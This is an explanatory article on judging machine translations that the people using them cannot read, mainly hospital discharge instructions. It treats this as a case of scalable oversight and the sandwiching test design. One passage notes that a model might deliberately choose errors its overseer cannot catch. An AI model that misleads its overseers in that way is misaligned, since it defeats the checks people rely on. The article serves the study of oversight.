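# Overseeing AI outputs that the people relying on them cannot check: the case of machine translation

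## Why translation is a test case for oversight without the ability to check

Machine translation software converts text from one human language into another. Most people who use it cannot read one of the two languages, so they act on a text without being able to tell whether it is right. For example, an emergency physician in the United States may need to discharge a patient who reads only Chinese. The physician types instructions in English covering the diagnosis, the medicines, the follow-up appointment, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. Google Translate produces a Chinese version, and the physician, who cannot read it, has to decide whether to give it to the patient.

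Someone who reads both languages could check the translation, but such a person often can't be found in time. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports that a professional written translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly several days. Interpreters, who work with speech, can be just as hard to reach. In *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians, one of whom described waiting on hold for 15 minutes around six in the morning, giving up, and using Google Translate "out of sheer desperation". Withholding the machine translation isn't a safe default either, because it may leave the patient with instructions in English or with none. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation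 Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in it.

Machine translation is useful for studying the oversight of AI because a bilingual person can check afterwards whether a physician was right to use or reject a translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese which translated sentences they would give to a patient. Three bilingual physicians supplied the answer key, so the researchers could count mistakes that the 65 physicians could not see themselves.

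### Checking an output, having a signal about it, and having the authority to use it

People easily run these three things together, and much of the confusion about overseeing AI outputs comes from doing so.

Checking a translation means comparing it with the source to see whether the meaning is the same. The checker must read both languages and, for a medical text, must also know medical usage, such as that a "positive" test result may be bad news. A monolingual user, someone who relies on a translation but can read only one of the two languages, cannot make this comparison.

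A signal is anything the user can observe that tends to go with a good or a bad translation. Many people use backtranslation, in which they machine-translate the output back into their own language and compare the result with what they wrote. Quality estimation (QE) automatically predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. A QE system takes the source and the output and either scores the whole segment (the unit of translation, usually a sentence) or marks single words as doubtful.

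A signal about a translation's quality can be right most of the time without showing the user what the translation says. Mehandru and colleagues gave some physicians a label based on a QE score, such as one stating that the meaning was "consistent with the source". A physician who reads that label learns how a model rated the Chinese sentence, but still does not know what the sentence tells the patient to do.

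Authority is permission to act on the output, and it comes from an employer, a professional body or the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, American health programs that use machine translation for critical text, or where accuracy is essential, must have a qualified human translator review the result. Neither a high QE score nor a physician's confidence removes that duty. Someone who can check a translation may also lack the authority to approve it. For example, a patient's bilingual twelve-year-old might see that a page is wrong, but the same rule forbids these programs to rely on a minor child to interpret, except as a temporary measure in an emergency. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately excluded authority from their experiment by telling participants to answer without concern for lawsuits or regulatory requirements.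 Their results are therefore evidence about how well physicians use signals, but not about whether physicians should be the ones deciding.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for human oversight in general. They argue that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognize that action is needed and the control to carry it out, and they warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it. The physician with the Chinese page has plenty of control, since nothing leaves the room without the physician's decision, but lacks the understanding. A signal can make up for some of that lack, though how much has to be measured.

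### Outbound and inbound use

A monolingual user who sends a translation (outbound use) can read only the original, while one who receives a translation (inbound use) can read only the translation. According to *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), the author of an outbound message is responsible for making sure the recipient will understand it correctly, while the reader of an inbound one knows that a machine produced it and is responsible for interpreting it with that in mind. *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopet* (2019) gives filling in a foreign-language form as an everyday example of outbound use and browsing a foreign website as an example of inbound use.

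The outbound user knows what the message was meant to convey and can reword any phrase they notice is ambiguous. But they can understand almost none of the output, apart perhaps from a dosage in digits or a drug name in Latin letters. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) describes an English speaker during the COVID-19 pandemic who wants to pass official guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor and cannot tell whether the Spanish version contains a dangerous mistake. An inbound user can read the output and become suspicious if it is garbled or makes no sense in context. However, they cannot read the original, so they have no reason to suspect a translation that is clear and plausible but wrong.

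Responsibility and harm need not fall on the same person. In 2017, as Deng and colleagues recount, Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Whoever acted on the translation was an inbound user with a duty to interpret it carefully, but the error harmed the man who had written the post.

The discharge page is both an outbound and an inbound use of translation. It is outbound for the physician and inbound for the patient, who reads the Chinese but not the English and may not know that a machine wrote it. Because each of them can read only one of the two texts, neither can compare them.

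### Adequacy and fluency

Researchers who assess translations have long scored adequacy and fluency separately. Adequacy is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how naturally it reads in its own language. The definitions vary between studies. Wu and colleagues define adequacy as the estimated amount of information that the translation conveys, and Martos and colleagues also score "meaning" as a separate item.

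Fluency and accuracy need separate scores because a fluent translation can be wrong. Suppose the English instruction is "Stop taking the blood thinner two days before the procedure", and the translation says, in faultless Chinese, "Start taking the blood thinner two days before the procedure." A reader of Chinese would find nothing odd in the sentence, but a patient who followed it could bleed dangerously during the operation.

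Real systems have made errors of this kind. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) describes an instruction that began "Hold the kidney medicine", where "hold" means "stop taking for now" in hospital English. Google Translate's Chinese version told the patient to keep taking the medicine until they talked to their kidney doctor, and the study's clinicians rated the potential harm as life-threatening. Most physicians would have seen nothing wrong with the English sentence, because they use "hold" this way every day.

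Fluency is a poor stand-in for adequacy, though it is the quality that an inbound user can judge. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which fluent output falsely suggested to users that a translation was reliable. Deng and colleagues add that better systems may make the problem harder in one way, because users who see mostly good translations come to trust the system more and have less reason to watch for the rare bad one. Machine output is also not always fluent. In the study by Martos and colleagues, professional translators gave the machine's Chinese a mean of 3.02 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.91 for the human translations. The patient might at least take clumsy Chinese as a warning, but the physician cannot judge either its fluency or its adequacy.

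### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

The physician's difficulty is a small instance of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on a shortage of human attention, describing the problem as one of using a limited amount of oversight effectively when training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on a shortage of human competence, describing the problem as one of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

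Translation has both shortages. A hospital's translators may be excellent but have far more pages than they can read, while the physician couldn't check even one page, however long they spent on it. Translation only partly fits the 2022 definition, however, because the software is better than the physician at Chinese but worse at medicine, including deciding what the patient should do next. The wording in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) fits more closely. It covers systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator, and even a strong doctor can be a weak evaluator of Chinese.

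Methods for scalable oversight are awkward to test. If nobody can judge the output, nobody can say whether the supervision worked. Bowman and colleagues set out a way around this called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where the AI system is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the system. They may use any tool or technique, including the system itself, but no help from experts, and that rules out anything the experts have already written.
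2. They continue until they are convinced that the system is performing well.
3. Only then do the experts come in, to grade the result and show how far the non-experts' confidence was justified.
4. The researchers revise the method of supervision and repeat the cycle.

Researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, without expert feedback, so that people could rely on it where no expert can grade the output. Bowman and colleagues' first trial used exam questions and questions about long stories.

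Translation suits this design well. The non-expert is the monolingual user, the system is the translator, and bilingual people can supply the answer afterwards. Researchers can screen for the missing skill largely by asking participants which languages they know. People also already decide whether to send a translation outside the laboratory. That matters because *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, whereas Mehandru and colleagues note that quality estimation (QE) has already proved useful in guiding the work of professional translators.

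However, experts are rarely excluded as strictly as the design requires. QE systems learn from people's scores or corrections of earlier translations. Mehandru and colleagues also had a bilingual physician judge 125 sentences from a related dataset, and used those judgments to set the boundaries between their quality labels. The physicians in the experiment had no expert to ask, but the labels they saw were based on expert judgments about other sentences. Using expert judgments this way is sensible in a hospital, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence than a strict sandwiching experiment would be about tasks for which no such judgments exist.

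### Two limits of the case

Translation errors are ordinarily accidental. In the material that Khoong and colleagues studied, a clinician had mistyped "low back strain" as "low back stain", and the Chinese translation referred to a spot on the back. The abbreviation "ED", for emergency department, was translated into Chinese as the education department. A system that errs in this way is not choosing mistakes that its overseer will miss. Bowman and colleagues want oversight that also works when a model intentionally misleads, and a signal that catches ordinary mistranslations has not been shown to do that. General-purpose language models now do some translation, so deliberate errors are conceivable, but the evidence on translation concerns unintentional ones.

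The other limit is that an expert usually exists somewhere, even if not on the ward when needed. The problem is different for a few language pairs, where hardly anyone is qualified. Experts' judgments are also good but imperfect. The three bilingual physicians who graded translations for Mehandru and colleagues disagreed about some of the clinical risks and had to meet to settle them. Martos and colleagues found errors likely to affect care in 20% of the sections that professionals had translated into Chinese, and in 7% of the sections translated into Spanish, whether by professionals or by machine. Sandwiching requires a gap in ability between the system and the expert, and by this measure the gap had closed in Spanish.

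### What an overseer has to do

A hospital that wants to use translations its physicians cannot read must first find out what monolingual users miss when they have only their own judgment. It then needs to define a serious error as one that could harm recipients by changing what they do, so that a reversed instruction counts for more than a clumsy phrase. Next, it can choose how to compute a quality signal and test how many serious errors the signal catches, since average scores may hide this. The results help the hospital set a threshold score above which translations go out without expert review, and it has to keep auditing the ones that pass. It must also decide whether physicians see a score, a backtranslation, a warning or some combination when deciding to use a translation. Someone needs the authority to say which uses are low-risk enough for these checks to replace a bilingual reviewer.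 The hospital also needs a plan for patients whose language nobody available can read.

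## How people judge translations they cannot read

Before giving physicians an aid for judging translations, a hospital needs to know what problems they would notice without one. An alert for clumsy wording would add little if they already spot it. Much of the evidence on unaided judgment concerns inbound use, in which people read text translated into their own language.

### The museum experiment

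*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message describing a place she had been and an English translation of it. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs matched the Spanish message, and rated their confidence in that choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

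The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

- **Fluency errors that did not affect the choice.** A message about speakers hanging from a tree became "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", which still pointed to the right photograph.
- **Adequacy errors that did not affect the choice.** The Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". One photograph showed a floor covered in characters and the other a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, so the floor was still the better match.
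- **Adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong photograph.** Here the researchers used the same mistranslation about letters and signs, but replaced the girl with a wall of sticky notes about favorite foreign words. A visitor who believed the word "write" would choose the notes.

How visitors fared depended on how much Spanish they said they knew.

| Spanish | Visitors | Rated fluency errors below correct translations | Rated adequacy errors below correct translations | Chose less accurately after a misleading error |
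|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Overall, a fluency error cut the odds of a better quality rating to about a twentieth of those for a correct translation (a coefficient of −2.97 in log-odds). A misleading adequacy error cut the odds of choosing the right photograph to about a ninth (−2.18), so someone who would be right nine times in ten with a correct translation would be right only about half the time with a misleading one. But the kind of error made no significant difference to visitors' confidence, so those who were about to choose wrongly had little sense that they might be wrong.

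Visitors with no Spanish did not mark down even words like "aol", which is odd because English speakers with no access to the Spanish had noticed the fluency errors when the researchers tested their material. But the group had only 63 people, about 21 for each of the three kinds of error, so the study could have missed a real tendency to notice them. The finding that fluent Spanish speakers performed well rests on even fewer people, about 12 per kind of error.

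The result for the 353 visitors who knew some Spanish is more reliable and matters more in practice. They noticed bad English but missed wrong meanings. Deng and colleagues interviewed a surgeon who used Google Translate only for Spanish, because the surgeon could tell whether the Spanish output was correct. The museum results suggest that a person needs to know a good deal of Spanish to make that judgment reliably.

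The task made errors easier to catch than usual in some ways. Half the translations contained an error, and the researchers asked about quality every time, which probably put visitors on their guard. Some of the Spanish also resembles English, so a visitor could notice that one misleading translation had "classroom" where the Spanish had "auditorio". An English-speaking physician would get no such hint from Chinese characters.

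### What changed after an error had consequences

At the end, Xiao and colleagues asked visitors to rate their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The mean was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless adequacy errors and 2.90 among those who had seen misleading ones. The difference is statistically significant but is only a fortieth of the scale's range. Among visitors who had seen fluency errors, which had done them no harm, the mean was 2.81, not significantly different from the mean for misleading errors.

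Experiencing the effect of an error also changed how people tried to judge the translations. Visitors in the misleading group were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English (a coefficient of 1.78), while those who saw harmless adequacy errors (−1.95) or fluency errors (−2.30) were less likely to. But comparing the texts did not help people who knew too little Spanish to do it well. The visitors also got immediate feedback, which a physician who sends a patient home with a translated page may never get.

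Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish over-relied on the translations because they could not assess them, rather than because they were convinced the translations were right. This fits the results, but the task forced some of the reliance, since visitors had to pick a photograph and could not decline or ask someone. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, by contrast, monolingual users could decide against sharing a translation.

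### Why fluency sways trust

The idea that fluency affects trust more than adequacy comes from a small survey. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five machine-translated news passages. After each one, respondents rated their trust in the system, then read a human translation and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same passages except the fourth, where 29 people saw another good translation, 28 saw a fluent but misleading one, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning.

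The clumsy translation lowered mean trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered as soon as respondents saw the next good passage. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. The researchers had expected the misleading translation to lower trust the most, because earlier work on automation had found that people lose more trust when they accept bad advice than when they reject it.

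This pilot used only one example of each error. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the respondents who had understood all the others misunderstood it, so respondents may have been reacting to a text they could not use rather than to bad style. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether people in the misleading group realized, after reading the human translation, that the machine translation had misled them. Anyone who missed the discrepancy had no reason to lose trust. The museum experiment partly addresses this problem, because its visitors learned that they had chosen wrongly, though not why. Even then, misleading errors did not put them off significantly more than clumsy wording did.

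A simple explanation for the pattern is that readers who cannot compare a translation with its source judge it by its fluency. This worked better with older software, which often produced awkward sentences that made readers cautious. Newer neural systems learn to translate from large collections of example translations. Martindale and Carpuat note in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (2025) that these systems write more fluently but sometimes produce text detached from the meaning of the source. Savoldi and colleagues add that large language models make the problem worse by sounding confident even when they are wrong.

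Readers go by more than fluency, however. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) studied what makes a translation believable, meaning that someone who has not seen the source thinks the translation probably matches its meaning. They had 63 professional translators score translations of talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators scored fluency and believability before they saw the source, and adequacy afterwards. Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73).

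A reader's impression of a translation carries some information about its accuracy. Readers tended to disbelieve sentences that made no sense, such as "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine", even when the grammar was sound. But they can miss an error that produces a sensible sentence, and they can doubt an accurate translation of something strange. For example, the translators did not believe "I am the emperor of orange", although it was an adequate translation.

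About 22% of segments were believable but inadequate. This figure can't be used to estimate how often today's systems mislead people, because Martindale and colleagues deliberately chose systems likely to make such errors and counted a segment as inadequate if it scored below average. Their judges were skilled linguists, whose sense of what is believable may differ from an ordinary reader's.

Experience with machine translation does not remove the difficulty. In the 2025 study, 12 intelligence analysts who used it regularly read a single translation of each Persian comment. They identified the writer's attitude correctly 67.7% of the time when the translation was poor and 72.5% when it was good. Unlike the museum visitors, the analysts in the wider study tended to be more confident when they were right, so practice may help people sense when they are likely to be wrong.

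### What people do instead of checking

Outside such experiments, people have more than one sentence to judge by. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, recorded 19 text conversations in which pairs of people played roles such as landlord and tenant. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and each saw only Google Translate's version of the other's messages. When the researchers later went through the transcripts with the participants, they found misunderstandings that neither person had noticed.

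When a conversation flowed, participants took this as evidence that the translations were accurate. In one chat, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about the nanny's experience with allergies and training with an epinephrine injector. The nanny, reading in Igbo, thought the message said that the child was stubborn and replied, "I can handle them." The parent accepted this as an answer about the allergy. The person playing the nanny said in the interview, "I understood everything," and noticed the mistake only after seeing the transcript. Such unnoticed errors were rare, but this one shows how context can make a wrong translation more convincing, because the reply made sense to both people.

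When participants noticed a problem, they usually carried on without asking about it. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages where the reader ignored the confusing part, 21 where the reader guessed, and 20 where the reader asked for clarification. The counts are rough because they depend partly on what people mentioned afterwards. Guessing often kept the conversation going, but senders tended to take any relevant reply as proof that they had been understood.

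Rephrasing was difficult too, because the writers could not tell which version translated better. One participant kept simplifying a request until "can you please clean the building for me" had become "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow". Some participants also blamed the other person for the software's errors. A tenant's polite question about when someone could fix the ceiling reached the landlord as "Please hurry up", and the landlord thought the tenant was being rude.

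Many people ask someone who knows both languages. In *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI*, Liebling, Lahav and colleagues (2020) studied 16 migrant workers in Chennai who spoke Hindi but not Tamil, the main local language, and nine immigrants in the United States who spoke little English. All the workers in Chennai had relied on a friend, a relative or even a stranger to interpret. One gave up his privacy by having another patient explain his medical problem to a hospital receptionist. Parents who used their children as interpreters sometimes suspected them of leaving things out in meetings with the children's teachers.

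A helper may translate better than software, but a monolingual user cannot check the helper either. One immigrant in the United States relied on his brother to talk to their landlord about a broken water heater. The landlord became angry, and the man could not tell why. "I really don't know what my brother is saying or not saying," he told researchers.

Eight of the nine immigrants used Google Translate, mostly for short exchanges. One guessed the meaning of clumsy translations, and another repeated her words when the app produced obscenities. Both were responding to errors they could see. Liebling and colleagues also cite research in which people wanted a word-by-word translation alongside the ordinary one so they could verify it themselves.

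Clinicians have more systematic methods, developed largely through working with human interpreters. According to Deng and colleagues, they use simpler words, watch the patient's face and gestures, and ask the interpreter to translate back what the patient just heard. Some compare how long the interpreter spoke to the patient with how long the interpreter took to report it back. They also use teach-back, in which the patient repeats the plan in their own words. This tests the patient's understanding, which matters most. But if the same software translates the patient's answer, a second error could hide the first or make a patient who understood seem confused. Teach-back also requires the patient to be present, so it cannot catch an error in a message sent later.

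### Behavior when the stakes are real

The museum visitors, survey respondents and role-players had nothing to lose by being wrong, and people might take more care when they do. Robertson and Díaz acknowledge that a real parent might try harder to confirm that a nanny had understood about an allergy. Deng and colleagues found that clinicians tended to call an interpreter to get a patient's consent, and to use Google Translate for tasks they saw as less risky, such as taking a medical history. That is sensible only if they judge the risk correctly. Taking a history can be risky too, because that is when a patient would mention a drug allergy.

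Field interviews cover real stakes. Liebling and colleagues spoke to a housekeeper who had lost clients because they were impatient with her translation app, a loss that no laboratory task would reproduce. However, the people interviewed could describe only the errors they had discovered, and without correct translations to compare against, nobody knows how many they missed. Observing people at work would help, but it can burden them. Deng and colleagues report that one of them dropped a plan to observe COVID-19 testing volunteers who used machine translation, because the volunteers were already overworked.

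People may not check a translation even when the stakes are high and they have the means to check. Martindale and colleagues recount that the Israeli police who acted on Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" chose not to consult an Arabic speaker first.

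## Which errors are serious, and how often they occur

A hospital has to define serious errors before it can count them. Researchers grade errors by how faulty the wording is, by whether they are on a list of dangerous types, or by what could happen to someone who acts on them, so the same translation can pass under one definition and fail under another.

### Three kinds of definition

Translation researchers mostly grade linguistic severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a detailed and widely used scheme, a professional translator marks the stretch of text containing each error and gives the error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error usually adds 5 points to the score and a minor one adds 1, so a lower total is better. Some versions add a critical level above major.

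Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, count 36 subcategories of error in the core version of MQM and about 200 in the full one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) omits most of these subcategories. Annotators mark major and minor errors, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where 66 means that most of the meaning is preserved. They mark an error as major if it seriously changes the meaning, but also if it makes the text hard to read or less usable, so a major error may be harmless.

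Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, set lesser errors aside and list only critical ones. They define a critical error as a drastic change of meaning that can mislead people and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial implications. Their list has seven categories:

- toxicity, where the translation adds, removes or alters abuse or hatred
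- health and safety risks
- names of people, organizations and places
- negation and sentiment, such as a lost "not"
- numbers, dates, times and units
- instructions that would no longer lead to the intended result
- other critical changes, such as swapping the subject and object of a sentence

The software can cause any of these by mistranslating something, leaving it out or inventing it. The list shows annotators where to look, but they still have to judge the consequences, because the guidelines limit them to flagging errors that could be catastrophic.

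Clinical studies rate the consequences of errors directly. The three bilingual physicians who supplied the answer key for Mehandru and colleagues rated each translation as clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant, highly significant, or life-threatening. Khoong and colleagues used three ratings: nonsignificant, significant, and life-threatening. Both teams took their scales from research on interpreters' errors during medical visits.

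Martos and colleagues instead called an error clinically impactful if it would harm the patient, impair care or delay care. One translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding, where the English meant a feeding tube. This counted as harming the patient. Another told patients to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. This counted as impairing care, although most readers would realize something was wrong.

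### One wrong digit

Suppose the English instruction to a patient is to take 1 mg of the blood thinner warfarin each evening, but the translation gives the dose as 7 mg. This one-character mistake is a major error under the MQM formula, which deducts 5 points for it. A translation with the right dose but six clumsy phrases loses 6 points, so it ranks lower.

In Al Sharou and Specia's list, the wrong dose is a number error, like a wrong price or appointment time. A clinician would probably call it life-threatening, because seven times the intended dose could cause severe bleeding, but might call the same change of digit insignificant if the medicine were a vitamin. Rating an error's consequences therefore takes medical knowledge that a translator may not have. When translators working for Martos and colleagues were unsure of an error's clinical effect, two pediatricians scored it.

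The definitions also give different results in real data. Mehandru and colleagues had physicians judge translations of 28 sentences, chosen partly for their complexity. The physicians rated 15 translations adequate but only 11 clinically insignificant, so at least four adequate translations carried some risk. They rated 13 inadequate but saw moderate or greater risk in only nine, so at least four inadequate translations carried little or no risk. A faithful translation can also fail. Khoong and colleagues counted the Chinese for the mistyped "low back stain" as inaccurate because a reader of the English would have understood "strain", though an MQM annotator comparing the two texts might have found nothing to mark.

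### How far experts agree

In 2021, the organizers of a competition had three professional translators label each of 10,000 translations for critical errors, and the translators often disagreed. Al Sharou and Specia tried again on a smaller scale with clearer guidance. They chose 100 sentences from comments on Wikipedia, half of them with features such as misspellings and abbreviations. They had software translate the sentences into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and gave the translations in each language to three translators. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

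| | Chinese | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a critical error? | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Which type is it? | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The translators agreed fairly well on whether there was a serious error, but less well on what the error was. The figures may overstate agreement, since the researchers picked the sentences by hand and suspected that two of the Chinese translators had worked together. Training seemed to help. In Italian and Arabic, the translator who had attended the training and the one who had asked for clarification agreed closely (0.91 and 0.84). They agreed less with the third translator, who had only read the guidelines (0.64 to 0.70).

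A published error rate depends on the time and care annotators take as well as on the software. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-examine English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The official annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked an average of 0.22 major errors in it. The professionals took 6.3 minutes and marked 1.74, nearly eight times as many. A third group, who had proven English but did not need a translation degree, followed almost the same ESA procedure as the official annotators. They took about two and a half minutes and marked 1.68. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who the annotators were and how long they took, rather than from the scheme they used.

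Even careful bilingual readers can overlook an error until someone points it out. In *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), 22 people scored translations of difficult sentences twice, first unaided and then with a note explaining what in each sentence was likely to be mistranslated. The mean score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 77 to 68 out of 100, while the score for human translations rose from 81 to 91. The gap between them was only 4 points without the notes and 23 with them, though some annotators may have deferred to the notes, which came from the same people who wrote the human translations.

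### The 2019 emergency-department study

Later researchers often cite the clinical figures from Khoong and colleagues. An earlier study had found that only 60% of Google Translate's Spanish translations of patient education materials were accurate, and that 4% had serious errors. Google changed its translation algorithm in 2017, and Khoong and colleagues wanted to know how the new version handled text that clinicians had written for individual patients.

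The study used 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions, deliberately including extra ones with medication changes and common complaints. Google Translate translated all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, and human translators translated the results back into English. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence kept the overall content of the original. Two clinicians also rated the potential harm from each inaccurate sentence, and a third settled disagreements. A second translator reviewed the sentences that seemed inaccurate, in case the fault lay in the translation back into English. No second translator reviewed the sentences that seemed accurate, so the study could have missed errors that the first translator had unwittingly corrected.

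| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sentences | 53 (8%) | 125 (19%) |
| Sentences with potential for clinically significant or life-threatening harm | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |
| Potentially harmful share of inaccurate sentences | 28% | 40% |

Medication instructions were riskier than average, with potential for harm in 6% of the Spanish sentences and 16% of the Chinese ones. Some errors stemmed from the clinicians' writing. When the English had a spelling or grammar mistake, 41% of the Chinese translations were inaccurate and 25% were potentially harmful. After adjustment for other features of the sentences, such mistakes multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages. Colloquial English was also a risk. In a list of reasons to return to the hospital, "if you pass out" became "if it happens outside" in Spanish and "if you pass" in Chinese.

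Patients receive a whole page of instructions, averaging six or seven sentences, so their chance of receiving a potentially harmful error is higher than the 8% rate per sentence. The Chinese pages contained one potentially harmful sentence for every two patients, and the Spanish pages about one for every seven. If the errors were spread randomly, about 41% of the Chinese pages and 14% of the Spanish pages would have had at least one. The extra medication changes in the sample may have raised these rates. The study did not include professional translations for comparison, so it could not show how many such errors a human translator would have made.

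### Later studies of discharge instructions

Spanish and Chinese are among the easier languages for translation software. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers of seven languages check 20 common phrases. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy in that study ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian, with Farsi at 67.5%. HealthDay (2024) reports a similar gap in a study of 20 standardized instructions for children's conditions. Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

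Martos and colleagues compared software with professionals, using 34 real sets of instructions from a children's hospital. They chose a Microsoft system built for translation over a large language model, partly because hospital staff feared that a language model would invent text. Professional translators graded the output in 148 sections of 30 to 80 words without knowing who or what had produced it. The table gives the share with clinically impactful errors.

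| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Martos and colleagues assessed sections, which are longer than sentences, and counted errors that would only delay care, so their 52% for Chinese does not mean that software had become several times worse since 2019. By the same standard, more than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions also had an error. The comparison within each row is more informative than any single figure. In Spanish, the software's ten flawed sections were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' ten over four, a difference that could be due to chance.

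Large language models have done better in the few languages that clinical researchers have tested. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency-department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, according to the review *Beyond translation* (2026), ChatGPT-4 was about 89% accurate and Google Translate about 80%, and at most 6% of instruction sets had potentially harmful errors. In early results from Khoong's *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, GPT was 94.6% accurate in Chinese and Google Translate 89.5%. Google Translate's accuracy in Chinese was 81% in the 2019 study, but that study used different texts.

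The best result comes from *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026). After refining their prompt on other samples, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 randomly chosen sets of real instructions into Spanish. Two physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations a mean of 5.0 out of 5 for severity, where 5 is best. One reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", but further review found it to be an acceptable regional variant.

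When a test of *n* random items finds no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 100 Spanish instructions, that is 3%. Wu and colleagues found five potentially harmful errors in translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot and none in those by ChatGPT-4. But each tool produced only 12 translations (four sets of instructions in three languages), so ChatGPT-4's true rate could still be as high as about 22%.

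### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

The language models in these hospital studies date from 2024 or earlier. Evaluations of general translation cover newer ones, though not on medical text. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgments of translations of news, social media posts, speech, fiction and other texts. The organizers had picked many of these texts for their difficulty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

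In 13 of the 14 language pairs that annotators scored with ESA, the best system averaged between 82 and 95 out of 100, including 90.5 for English to Chinese. The exception was English to Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, where the best system scored 11.5. Few translated texts exist in such languages for software to learn from, and the output is also hard to judge. When several annotators scored the same Maasai translations, the correlation between their scores was only 0.17, compared with 0.23 for Chinese and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

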